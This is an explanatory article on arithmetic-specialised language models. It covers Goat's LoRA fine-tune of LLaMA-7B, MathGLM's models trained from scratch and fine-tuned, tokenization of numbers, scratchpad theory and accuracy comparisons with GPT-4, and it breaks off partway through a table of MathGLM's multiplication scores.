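# Arithmetic-specialised fine-tunes of open language models: Goat, MathGLM and their successors

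## What is an arithmetic-specialised fine-tune, and why was one made?

An arithmetic-specialised fine-tune is a language model given extra training on sums, products and similar exercises so that it can do arithmetic without a calculator. A short program generates the exercises, and can produce millions of them with correct answers using very little computation. In 2023 two research groups each used such exercises to train a fairly small model that multiplied large whole numbers more accurately than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

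*Goat* (Liu and Low, 2023), from the National University of Singapore, describes a fine-tune of LLaMA-7B, Meta's openly available model with seven billion parameters, on about a million problems. The fine-tuned model came out in May and got 96.7% of products of two five-digit numbers right, while GPT-4 got none. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, introduced MathGLM in September. Its arithmetic models have 10 million to 2 billion parameters and were trained from scratch. Only MathGLM's models for Chinese word problems started from an existing model, GLM, so only those are fine-tunes in the strict sense.

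Training of this kind could bring out a skill that the model had already picked up from ordinary text (elicitation) or supply a skill it lacked (teaching). The number of examples and trained parameters is a clue to which happened, because elicitation should take fewer of both. MathGLM's arithmetic models had no earlier training, so they learned everything they can do from the exercises, which makes them a useful comparison for Goat.

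### Tokens, training and answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "7 × 8 =", a good model assigns most of the probability to "56", or to "5" and then "6" if each digit is a separate token.

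Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by running it over a huge body of general text (trillions of tokens, for LLaMA) and changing them slightly so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Such text contains "7 × 8 = 56" many times, but there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and almost none of their products can have appeared in it.

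Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a narrower dataset, starting from the pretrained parameters. One of Goat's training records pairs the question "593295 times 7" with the answer "593295 * 7 = 4153065". Training from scratch skips pretraining, so the parameters start as random numbers and the model has to learn even what the digit 7 means from the arithmetic records.

A model can answer an arithmetic question directly or with written steps, also called chain of thought. Asked for 29 + 57, a model answering directly just writes 86. With written steps, it first writes that 9 + 7 makes 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and then 86. The example comes from *Show Your Work* by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), who named the space for such working a "scratchpad". They argued that it helps because a transformer, the type of network behind all these models, does a fixed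 amount of computation before each token. A direct answer also begins with the leading digit, so the model has to work out the effect of every carry, from right to left, before it writes anything. Written steps spread that work over many tokens and keep the intermediate results in the text.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 additions of one to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add when trained on written steps, but models of every size failed when trained on direct answers, even though spaces between the digits made each digit its own token. Goat, which is seven times as large as the biggest of these models, later learned to add without written steps.

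Multiplication produces much larger column totals than addition does. When a person adds two numbers on paper, no column ever carries more than 1. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) contrasts this with 99 × 99, where the tens column collects 9 × 9 twice, plus 8 carried from the units. The total is 170, so the column carries 17. With longer numbers, the columns hold more products and the carries grow.

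Scoring matters too, because wrong products are often nearly right. In *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for 71786 × 21638 and got 1,551,402,068. The true product is 1,553,305,468, so the answer has the right length, six correct digits out of ten, and an error of about 0.1%. It still gets no credit under exact match, the usual measure, which requires every digit to be right. Liu and Low scored GPT-4 by exact match and also by a softer measure that gives credit for correct digits. On five-digit by five-digit products (5D×5D), GPT-4 scored 0.0% on the first and 47.9% on the second. A model that scores zero on exact match can therefore still get many digits right. A sensible bar for calling a model reliable is 95% exact match on unseen problems within the range of digits it trained on.

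### How numbers become tokens

Models differ in how their tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens, treat numbers. Liu and Low compared several, and the difference between LLaMA and GPT-4 is clear from how they split one number and the shorter numbers made by dropping its final digits.

| Number | LLaMA's tokens | GPT-4's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 74815 | 7, 4, 8, 1, 5 | 748, 15 |
| 7481 | 7, 4, 8, 1 | 748, 1 |
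| 748 | 7, 4, 8 | 748 |
| 74 | 7, 4 | 74 |

LLaMA gives each digit its own token, so it has only ten digit tokens to learn. GPT-4 splits numbers into chunks of one to three digits, which makes 1,110 possible tokens, and it has to learn which digits each one contains. The chunks also don't always line up by place value. To add 74815 and 7481, GPT-4 must add the 5 inside the token "15" to the 1 that is a token by itself.

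Liu and Low suggest that tokenization may explain an odd result in their tests. GPT-4 added two 16-digit numbers correctly 94.1% of the time, but only 9.4% when one number had 16 digits and the other 8, which a person would find easier. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a 16-digit number ends in a single digit and an 8-digit number ends in a pair. As a result, no group in one number covers the same place values as a group in the other. A later result also suggests that tokenization affects accuracy. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 pairs of equally long numbers to add, from one digit to a hundred. GPT-5's tokenizer also groups digits in threes from the left, and its accuracy was significantly higher when the length was a multiple of three.

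Experiments that keep the model fixed and change only how it receives the numbers give better evidence. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, did this with T5, a pretrained model from Google, and training sets of 1,000 additions. T5's tokenizer splits numbers irregularly, so it might split 132 into 1 and 32, but 232 into 23 and 2. The model barely learned to add two-digit numbers this way and got no five-digit additions right. Putting spaces between the digits helped a good deal, and adding explicit place markers, which turn 832 into "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", brought accuracy close to 100% for numbers of up to 15 digits. Yet every format reached 97% or more once the training set was large enough, which suggests that for addition, awkward tokens mainly increase the number of examples a model needs.

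Multiplication was harder to learn. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (Muffo, Cocco and Bertino, 2023; first presented in 2022) fine-tuned the small GPT-2 model, with about 117 million parameters, on the same problems in three formats. On five-digit addition, the model scored 0% with plain numbers, 57.95% with spaces between the digits, and 72.85% when it first wrote each number out as units, tens, hundreds and so on. On two-digit multiplication, the three scores were 5.25%, 5.1% and 14.65%. The model had trained on up to 3,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs of numbers below 100, yet it failed on most of the rest. GPT-3 scored 29.2% on two-digit multiplication without fine-tuning, using only a few examples in its prompt.

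### LoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter of the model, which for a model of billions of parameters takes a great deal of memory. Liu and Low used a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, its weight matrices. A weight matrix W takes a list of d_in numbers, x, and turns it into a list of d_out numbers, Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the output becomes

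h = Wx + BAx

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and the rank r is much smaller than both d_in and d_out. LoRA therefore adds r(d_in + d_out) trained parameters for each matrix it is applied to. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the rank is 8, LoRA adds 16,000 trained parameters, compared with the million in W.

Training starts with B at zero and A at random values, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. After training, the engineer can add BA, which in practice is scaled by a constant factor, to W, and the result runs as fast as the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory for training to about a third. The method made it possible to train Goat on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

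Hu and colleagues chose LoRA because they hypothesised that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", and in some of their tests a rank of one or two was enough. These tests don't establish that LoRA can only bring out abilities a model already has, because they covered only language understanding, summarisation and database queries, with no arithmetic. The model can still learn something new while W is frozen, since BA can be any matrix within the limit on rank.

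### Arithmetic and language models in early 2023

In the spring of 2023, the best chatbots could reliably multiply only small numbers. Yuan and colleagues tried ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 25 products of whole numbers up to 100,000, and both missed all 25, although ChatGPT had made no mistakes with numbers up to 100. When Liu and Low tested GPT-4 that May, its accuracy fell from 99.4% on products of two-digit numbers to 30.3% with three-digit numbers and 5.3% with four-digit numbers. The usual remedy was to give the model a tool. Some systems, such as Toolformer, called an external calculator while generating text, and others had the model write a short program and then ran it. Earlier fine-tunes had not shown that a model could do without a tool. Nogueira and colleagues had trained theirs on addition and subtraction, Nye and colleagues had not tried long multiplication, and Muffo and colleagues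 had stopped at two-digit products with a poor score.

Calculators already do arithmetic, so Goat and MathGLM are easier to justify as experiments than as products. Yuan and colleagues gave a practical reason for improving a model's arithmetic, which is that a model solving a word problem step by step has to get the arithmetic right at every step. This matters only when the model has no calculator. Liu and Low, who made Goat, called arithmetic "a remarkable trait of human intelligence" that language models ought to possess as well, which is more a hope than a reason. Their better argument was that arithmetic is a clean setting for research, because a program can generate any number of problems, check every answer and vary one step of the working at a time. Yang and colleagues, who made MathGLM, wanted to refute the common assumption that language models cannot multiply numbers of more than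 eight digits without a tool.

### Multiplying without tools since then

GPT-4's scores are now out of date, at least for models that can write as much working as they like. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight leading models calculations on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals, and told them not to use calculators. Models that answered without reasoning first did very poorly at multiplication. None of them scored above 60% on a measure of how many significant digits are right before the first error. Results improved only when a model could write long working before its answer, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The researchers could not rule out hidden tool use by the commercial models, so they treat such scores as upper bounds.

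Direct answers have improved much less. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, to give only the product of two numbers, without tools, and looked for the smallest numbers it got wrong. It got every product right with both numbers up to 126, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. However, one early mistake is weak evidence of the overall error rate. The open model Qwen2.5-72B made its first mistake when one of the numbers reached 43, yet it got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right.

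Small models are a closer comparison for Goat and MathGLM. Bolton and colleagues tested several on direct answers in October 2026. Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters, got 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, nearly matching GPT-4's 2023 score on a different set of problems. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Gemma-4-E2B, a Google model of similar size, scored only 2.6%, although its tokenizer, like Qwen's, gives each digit its own token.

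## How does Goat teach LLaMA to multiply and divide?

Goat answers addition and subtraction problems directly, but for most multiplication and division problems it writes out intermediate steps first. To find out which kinds of problem needed these steps, Liu and Low fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one kind at a time and checked whether it could learn to answer directly. They then designed steps that reduce multiplication and division to the kinds it could learn to answer directly. Goat's training data contains the steps as well as the answers, so the model learns to write both.

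### Learnable and unlearnable tasks

Liu and Low call a task learnable if they can train the model to answer it directly, with sufficiently high accuracy, within a set number of epochs (passes through the training data). A task is unlearnable if the model still struggles after extensive training. The definition doesn't specify the accuracy or the number of epochs, so the labels describe how LLaMA-7B did in a particular experiment, not a mathematical property of the tasks.

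| Task | Example | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 59265395 | 59265395 | learnable |
| Splitting | 4536 | 4000 + 500 + 30 + 6 | learnable |
| Comparing | 8116449, 97863 | 8116449 > 97863 | learnable |
| Ordering | 3568, 9591, 8061 | 3568, 8061, 9591 | learnable |
| Addition | 1270769 + 264985867430 | 264987138199 | learnable |
| Subtraction | 40920 − 6173772696 | −6173731776 | learnable |
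| nD×1D | 591714761929184 × 4 | 2366859047716736 | learnable |
| nD÷1D | 339229815457 ÷ 4 | 84807453864 R 1 | learnable |
| nD×mD | 6983387 × 16919 | 118151924653 | unlearnable |
| nD÷mD | 64729486 ÷ 472 | 137138 R 350 | unlearnable |

In the last two rows, n and m are both greater than 1, and "R" stands for remainder. For these tests, Liu and Low gave the model a bare expression such as "593295 * 7" to continue with the result, so trouble with English phrasing could not affect the outcome. A few multi-digit problems were learnable. In 857483 × 400, for example, the model only has to multiply by 4 and copy two zeros, so Goat answers such problems directly.

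Liu and Low don't know why some tasks are learnable and others aren't. They suggest that it depends on how complex the pattern is and how much intermediate information the model has to hold at once. They note that people also find the unlearnable tasks hard to do in their heads, and that GPT-4 was good at long additions but poor at long multiplications when it answered directly. However, GPT-4's results only loosely match their classification. In their tests, it got 99.4% of products of two 2-digit numbers right, a task they class as unlearnable, but only 61.5% of products of a 16-digit number and a single digit, which they class as learnable. Which tasks are learnable also depends on the base model, since several other open models struggled even with long addition after fine-tuning on Goat's data.

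LLaMA's accuracy on two-digit multiplication depends on how long it is trained. There are only 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, so Liu and Low could put all of them in the training set. LLaMA still needed nearly ten epochs to reach about 90% accuracy with direct answers. Liu and Low attribute this success to overfitting, meaning that the model memorised the products without learning how to multiply. When the training answers included written steps, the model reached similar accuracy after one epoch.

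The saving is smaller than it sounds, because the answers with steps are longer. The direct answer to 24 × 79 has four digits, while Goat's version with steps has 34 characters, not counting spaces. One epoch with steps therefore contains nearly as much answer text as ten epochs without them. The comparison also doesn't test either model on new problems, because the training set already contained every product. It doesn't show whether longer multiplication could be learned with more training or a different method.

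### The theory behind the steps

Liu and Low's idea that unlearnable tasks can become learnable comes from *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022). The paper's theorem concerns a network that reads a problem, writes the results of a series of sub-tasks and then writes the answer. During training, the network is given the correct results of all earlier sub-tasks when it predicts the next one, but on a new problem it has to use its own results.

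An early mistake could therefore spoil every later step. Wies and colleagues show that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the separate steps, with each step measured on correct earlier results. A network that is very accurate at every step is then also accurate overall, as long as there aren't too many steps. They also prove that the network can learn each step. The training time they guarantee grows exponentially with the number of earlier values that a step depends on, but only polynomially with the number of steps, so many small steps take much less time to learn than one large one.

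Wies and colleagues' main example is a parity puzzle. The input is a string of d bits, and the task is to determine whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. The direct answer depends on d/2 bits at once. With intermediate steps, the network first writes the parity of two hidden bits, then of the next two, and so on. It then combines these results in pairs until one remains, so each step depends on only two earlier values. Wies and colleagues prove that a simple network can learn the puzzle this way with a number of training updates polynomial in d. Without the steps, an earlier result on gradient descent implies that the network does hardly better than guessing unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

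They extended the result to any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, because a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer and each gate's output can serve as a step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems are impossible to learn efficiently without the steps.

The theorem motivates Goat's method but doesn't prove that LLaMA needs written steps to multiply. Wies and colleagues proved it for a simple recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. They also tested the parity puzzle on a transformer the size of BERT-base. With 32 bits, it learned easily when given steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates. However, they say it is still unclear which tasks need decomposing and which a network can learn directly. Goat's steps are also much larger than those in the proof. When Goat adds two long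 numbers in one step, the first digit of the sum can depend on every digit of both numbers. Liu and Low had to find out by experiment that LLaMA can learn steps of this size.

Later theory is closer to present-day models. In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) studied transformers that learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. They proved that when the examples include worked steps, learning the whole task is only as hard as learning its hardest step. By that reasoning, a good decomposition has no step much harder than the rest, and this is a useful test of Goat's method.

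In *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, Baliga and Kim (2026) proved a limit on how well a simplified transformer can multiply, however it is trained. A transformer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and in the simplified version each head can select only a fixed number of tokens. If the numbers of layers and heads are also fixed, the model must write out working that grows at least in proportion to the length of the two numbers. With much less working, its chance of getting the exact product of two random numbers becomes exponentially small. The proof doesn't apply to LLaMA, whose heads can blend information from all earlier tokens. It also concerns very long numbers. In the one case where Baliga and Kim work out explicit constants, the limit starts above 8,192 bits, or roughly 2,500 decimal digits.

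### Multiplying 397 by 4429

Goat's working for a multiplication follows the distributive law, which lets it multiply one number by each digit of the other separately and add up the results. Given the prompt "Calculate 397 x 4429", it goes through five kinds of step:

1. It extracts the expression from the question and writes 397 × 4429.
2. It puts the larger number first and splits the smaller one by place value, giving 4429 × (300 + 90 + 7).
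3. It expands the bracket to get 4429 × 300 + 4429 × 90 + 4429 × 7.
4. It works out all the partial products and writes 1328700 + 398610 + 31003.
5. It adds the first two terms and copies the rest, which gives 1727310 + 31003, and repeats this until one number is left: 1758313.

Each step uses only tasks from the learnable list. Extraction and expansion are mostly copying. Step 2 combines ordering with splitting. Splitting 397 rather than 4429 keeps the working short because it produces three partial products instead of four. To multiply by 300 in step 4, the model multiplies by 3 and copies two zeros. Step 5 adds only two numbers at a time.

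A person multiplying 4429 by 3 on paper writes one digit at a time and keeps track of the carry. Goat instead writes 1328700, the product of 4429 and 300, from left to right in one go, so the model has to work out all the carries internally. The same is true of each addition. The written steps therefore replace one very hard calculation with several moderately hard ones.

The working gets long quickly because Goat copies every remaining term onto each new line. For two n-digit numbers with no zeros, it writes n partial products, then n − 1 terms on the next line, and so on down to the answer. That makes n(n + 1)/2 numbers, each with up to 2n digits, so the text grows roughly with the cube of n. Multiplying two six-digit numbers means writing 21 numbers of up to 12 digits, plus the split and the expansion. To keep the text short enough, Liu and Low limited multi-digit multiplication to products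 of at most 12 digits. They acknowledged that other methods might suit a language model better, but chose this one because people can easily follow it.

### Dividing 8914 by 64

For division, Goat repeatedly subtracts multiples of the divisor until what is left is smaller than the divisor. Suppose that the quotient has n digits, numbered from 0 on the right to n − 1 on the left. If D is the divisor and R_j is what remains after j subtractions, each line of working carries out

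R_(j+1) = R_j − D × q_k × 10^k, where k = n − (j + 1)

Here q_k is the digit of the quotient in position k, and R_0 is the number to be divided. (Liu and Low print the power of ten as 10^j, but their worked examples follow the version above.) For 8914 ÷ 64, Goat writes three lines:

- 8914 − 64 × 100 = 8914 − 6400 = 2514
- 2514 − 64 × 30 = 2514 − 1920 = 594
- 594 − 64 × 9 = 594 − 576 = 18

Since 18 is less than 64, the model stops, puts the digits 1, 3 and 9 together and answers 139 R 18.

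The hard part of each line is choosing the next multiple. To write "64 × 30", the model has to work out internally that 64 × 30 fits into 2514 and 64 × 40 doesn't, which takes a multiplication by a single digit and a comparison. Liu and Low tested this combination separately and found it learnable. They left out the working in two easy cases. When a number is divided by itself, Goat answers 1, and when the divisor is larger than the dividend, it answers 0 with the whole dividend as the remainder.

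### Training data and recipe

A Python script generated about a million question-and-answer pairs covering all four operations. Additions and subtractions have numbers of up to 16 digits, and divisions have quotients of up to six digits. Liu and Low sampled numbers on a logarithmic scale, which makes each length about equally common. If the script had picked evenly from 1 to 999,999, nine out of ten numbers would have had six digits. With logarithmic sampling, small numbers come up repeatedly, but long problems are almost never repeated.

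To make Goat respond to ordinary questions, Liu and Low inserted each expression into one of several hundred English templates, such as "What is the result of …?" and "Please help me calculate …". ChatGPT wrote most of the templates. The script also removed spaces at random or replaced the multiplication sign with "x" or "times". In the notes published with their code, Liu and Low say that some of the resulting questions are ungrammatical, but that this should do no harm if the model trains only on the answers. A typical record pairs "Calculate 37 times 3066" with the full working, from 3066 × (30 + 7) through 91980 + 21462 to 113442.

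Liu and Low trained the model on the million pairs once, in batches of 128, which makes about 7,800 updates. They applied LoRA with rank 64 to the four weight matrices in each attention layer, so the number of parameters they trained was roughly 1% of the number in LLaMA-7B. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is 0.0003 in the paper but 0.0001 in the published training command. A smaller fine-tuning run, on 100,000 additions of eight-digit numbers, took about an hour and a half on a single A10 graphics card and gave near-perfect accuracy.

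Because the model trains for a single epoch, nearly every long problem is new to it when it comes up, so the training error measures how well it handles unseen problems. Liu and Low found that this error stopped falling significantly after about a million examples. They therefore based the dataset's size on when more examples of all four operations mixed together stopped helping much, and didn't measure how few multiplication alone would need. They set the proportions of the tasks by trial and error, including fewer examples of multiplication and division by a single digit because the model learned these more quickly.

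### Accuracy against GPT-4

Liu and Low tested Goat and GPT-4 on the same questions with the same prompts. They used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to developers on 10 May 2023. The multiplication problems with two numbers of equal length, up to 5D×5D, came from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Liu and Low added the other problems in the table. The scores are the percentages of answers that matched exactly.

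| Problem | GPT-4 | Goat |
|---|---|---|
| 3D×3D | 30.3 | 97.8 |
| 4D×4D | 5.3 | 96.9 |
| 5D×5D | 0.0 | 96.7 |
| 6D×6D | 0.0 | 96.8 |
| 4D×8D | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| 16D×1D | 61.5 | 99.7 |
| 6D÷3D | 6.4 | 94.1 |
| 12D÷6D | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| 16D÷1D | 54.0 | 99.0 |

Goat exceeds the 95% threshold for reliability when multiplying two numbers of equal length, up to six digits each. It falls short when multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one (4D×8D) and on both kinds of long division. The 4D×8D score is puzzling because these products are as long as those of two six-digit numbers and need fewer steps, and Liu and Low don't explain it. Goat's wrong answers usually have most of the digits right. On 4D×8D, it scored 97.8% on the more lenient digit-by-digit measure.

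Goat's score of 96.8% on 6D×6D means its individual steps were very accurate. Such a problem usually involves six partial products and five additions. If the answer is right only when every step is right, the additions must have succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on average. But when asked separately to add two eight-digit numbers, Goat scored 97.8%. The additions inside a multiplication may be easier because the partial products end in zeros, or because the model doesn't have to extract them from an English question, but Liu and Low tested neither explanation.

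Goat wrote out its working in this comparison while GPT-4 answered directly, so Liu and Low ran GPT-4 again with "Solve it step by step" added to each prompt. GPT-4 then used ordinary long multiplication and long division, but its accuracy improved only marginally. It lined up digits wrongly, miscopied numbers and made mistakes when multiplying by a single digit. Sometimes the working was wrong but the final answer was right, which suggests that GPT-4 wasn't really using the working to get the answer.

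Liu and Low also put three worked examples of Goat's method in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 then got more answers right than with its usual long multiplication and division, and in the printed example it correctly multiplies 58061 by 3569. So part of Goat's advantage came from a better choice of steps, which GPT-4 could partly copy without fine-tuning. It is unclear how large a part, because Liu and Low give no accuracy figures for either of these tests. The evidence that Goat beat GPT-4 is strong for direct answers, but less precise when both models write out their working.

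It is also a claim about GPT-4 in 2023. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to multiply numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems per length tested and up to 32,768 tokens per answer. All three models got every product right.

### Which steps matter

To find out which steps Goat needs, Liu and Low trained models on 4D×4D multiplication with one step removed at a time, again in the stripped-down format. They compared how accuracy rose with the number of training examples. Removing the split or the expansion made little difference. The model can evidently go straight from 4429 × 397 to the partial products, and Liu and Low kept both steps only to make the working easier to read.

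Removing the term-by-term addition did much more harm. Without it, the model has to go straight from a line such as 1328700 + 398610 + 31003 to the total, and problems in the 4D×4D test usually have four numbers to add. With four numbers, a column can carry up to 3 instead of at most 1. By the standard of Yang, Li and Wipf, this single large sum becomes the hardest step, which determines how hard the whole task is.

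With no written steps at all, accuracy stayed at zero throughout training, both on 4D×4D multiplication and on 6D÷3D division. The model then has to find the partial products and add them up without writing any of them down. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) sets out what this involves. Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them a_i and b_j. The products that belong in column k add up to

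s_k = the sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

The answer's digit in that column is the last digit of the sum of s_k and the carry from the column to its right. That carry depends on the carry before it, and so on, so digit k can depend on every product a_i × b_j with i + j ≤ k. A model that answers directly has to write the leftmost digits first, and these can depend on nearly all of the products. Goat writes a running total into the text, so each new addition needs only that total and the next term.

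*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a much smaller model, which has six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, not counting the tables for its vocabulary. Kasliwal trained it first on Wikipedia text and then on arithmetic with written steps. For multiplication, the steps split both numbers into parts, multiply each part of one by each part of the other, and add all the results on one line, so two three-digit numbers produce nine terms to add at once.

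In Kasliwal's example, the model had to multiply 983 by 43. It found all six partial products correctly (36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9) but gave their sum as 43992 instead of 42269. The best version of the model got 11.2% of 1,000 multiplications of one- to three-digit numbers right, compared with 93.4% of additions within its training range. Kasliwal concluded that the long sum was the main obstacle and proposed adding two terms at a time, as Goat does, but didn't test this.

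Liu and Low's experiment with the missing step supports that proposal, at least for a model hundreds of times larger. But the long sum can't fully explain Kasliwal's result. In a quarter of the 1,000 test problems, the model had to multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit number, which normally leaves two terms to add. Even if all 112 correct answers came from this group of 250, the model failed on more than half of it. The model also used GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits numbers irregularly, and this could have lowered the score. Sampling could have lowered it too, because Kasliwal had the model pick each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one, which gives many chances for error in a long calculation. Kasliwal also trained each version only once, so some of the result could be chance.

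### Numbers longer than those in training

To test whether Goat had learned to add numbers of any length, as a person can, Liu and Low gave it additions with 17 or more digits, when its training had stopped at 16. Accuracy fell gradually as the numbers got longer. Kasliwal's tiny model, trained on additions of up to three digits, failed much more abruptly, getting none of 486 additions of four-digit numbers right. Its tokenizer may be part of the reason, because it often treats a three-digit number as one token but splits a four-digit one. That can't explain Goat's decline, because LLaMA's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token.

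Goat's high scores on unseen problems apply only to numbers of the lengths it trained on. Within that range, it had clearly learned more than a list of answers, since a million examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible 16-digit additions. Liu and Low tested longer numbers only on addition, which Goat does without writing out intermediate steps. They expected their method to handle longer multiplications and divisions too if the training data included them, though training would take correspondingly more resources.

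## What did MathGLM train, and was it a fine-tune?

Yang and colleagues used the name MathGLM for two separate sets of models. Only the word-problem models are fine-tunes, because they started from GLM, a family of general language models, or its chat version, ChatGLM.

| | Arithmetic models | Word-problem models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | GLM or ChatGLM |
| Parameters | 10 million, 100 million, 500 million or 2 billion | 335 million to 10 billion |
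| Training data | up to 50 million generated calculations | a dataset of 210,000 Chinese school problems |
| Task | work out a written expression | read a problem, write an expression and work it out |

The two sets of MathGLM models are easy to confuse. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report the arithmetic scores of a 2-billion-parameter model, then describe a different model as "our MathGLM, fine-tuned from GLM-10B". Their code page is clearer because it lists the downloads for each set separately. The name also covers *MathGLM-Vision* (2024), a later family of models that also take images as input.

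Yang and colleagues didn't train any GLM model on the arithmetic dataset, so they didn't directly test whether pretraining would have helped a model learn to calculate or reduced the number of examples it needed.

### Training from scratch

A Python script generated MathGLM's 50 million arithmetic records. They combine addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, and the numbers can be whole numbers, decimals, fractions, percentages or negative numbers. Yang and colleagues say each expression takes 2 to 10 steps to work out, although some of the examples they print take only one, such as 4 + 9 = 13. They don't report how many records contain a multiplication. Goat's million examples cover much less, since each uses only two whole numbers.

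The size of the numbers is also a little unclear. In the main text, Yang and colleagues say the numbers in the first stage of training had up to five digits, but in the appendix they give 10,000 as the limit for whole numbers, in which case almost none would have had five. Intermediate results can be much longer, because an expression can multiply several numbers together.

All four models are transformers that treat each digit as a separate token, as LLaMA does. The smallest has 15 layers. The two largest, with 500 million and 2 billion parameters (MathGLM-2B), both have 40 layers, so the 2-billion-parameter model is wider but no deeper. Each model trained on the full 50 million records for between 120,000 and 155,000 updates. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of records per update, so we can't tell how many times a model trained on each record.

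### One operation at a time

Like Liu and Low, Yang and colleagues put written steps into the training data, but the steps are of a different kind. One training record starts with 1912 × 6800 × 6022 − 7250 − 1624 and continues like this:

- 13001600 × 6022 − 7250 − 1624
- 78295635200 − 7250 − 1624
- 78295627950 − 1624
- 78295626326

Each line carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. To get from the first line to the second, the model has to multiply 13001600 by 6022 and write all 11 digits of the product at once. Goat would have split 6022 by place value and written out the partial products. MathGLM's steps break up a long expression but never a single multiplication. Asked for 1234 × 7809, the model simply writes 9636306, which is a direct answer. (It does write some working for other kinds of number. It turns percentages into decimals first, for example, and puts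 fractions over a common denominator before adding them.)

Yang and colleagues also tested models that went straight from the expression to the final result. Without the intermediate steps, accuracy on mixed expressions fell from 93.03% to 40.76% for MathGLM-2B and from 89.57% to 31.96% for the 500-million-parameter model. These figures show that working through a long expression one operation at a time helps. They don't measure the effect of partial products, since neither version used any.

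### Accuracy on mixed expressions

The main test consists of 9,592 expressions that come from the same distribution as the training data but don't appear in it. Yang and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The stricter measure compares the answer with the true value after rounding to two decimal places, and the looser one accepts any answer within 1% of the true value.

| Measure | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | MathGLM-10M | MathGLM-100M | MathGLM-500M | MathGLM-2B |
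|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct to two decimals (%) | 10.00 | 18.84 | 61.21 | 70.28 | 89.57 | 93.03 |
| Within 1% (%) | not given | not given | 97.83 | 99.28 | 99.41 | 99.71 |

For a whole-number result, the stricter measure is the same as exact match. It is looser for decimals, because 0.56 counts as correct for 5 ÷ 9 even though the training data gives 16 decimal places. It can still be hard to meet when the result is large. In one failure that Yang and colleagues print, the model answered 7034.9734 and the true value was 7034.9815. The answer counts as wrong because the two numbers round to 7034.97 and 7034.98.

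The looser measure counts most of the wrong answers as correct. More than a third of MathGLM-10M's answers were wrong but within 1% of the true value. In one printed failure, (3626 × 8919) ÷ 8861, the model wrote 32330294 for the product instead of 32340294. It then divided this wrong number correctly, so its final answer was off by 0.03%.

In three of the six printed failures, the only mistake is a product with one digit off by 1, which looks like a carrying error. Bolton and colleagues later found the same pattern in Qwen3.5-2B, a general model of similar size. When that model got a digit of a product wrong, it was off by 1 in 64% of cases for the ten-thousands digit and 85% for the hundred-thousands digit. They suggest that carry errors build up towards the left of the number.

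The examples chosen to show what MathGLM-2B can do include an answer with one wrong digit. The model gives 386⁵ as 8569125814176, but the correct value is 8569125894176.

GPT-4's score of 18.84% reflects the test as much as GPT-4's ability, because the expressions are long, often contain large numbers, and follow the pattern of MathGLM's own training data. Yang and colleagues also ran the models on MATH 401, a set of arithmetic problems compiled by Yuan and colleagues. MathGLM-2B scored 89.44% on it and GPT-4 scored 83.54%, which reduced MathGLM's lead from 74 points to about 6.

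### Multiplying two whole numbers

The most useful results for comparison with Goat are on BIG-bench multiplication problems where both factors have the same number of digits. The scores are percentages of correct answers, with every answer written without intermediate steps.

| Problem | 10M | 100M | 500M | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D×1D | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
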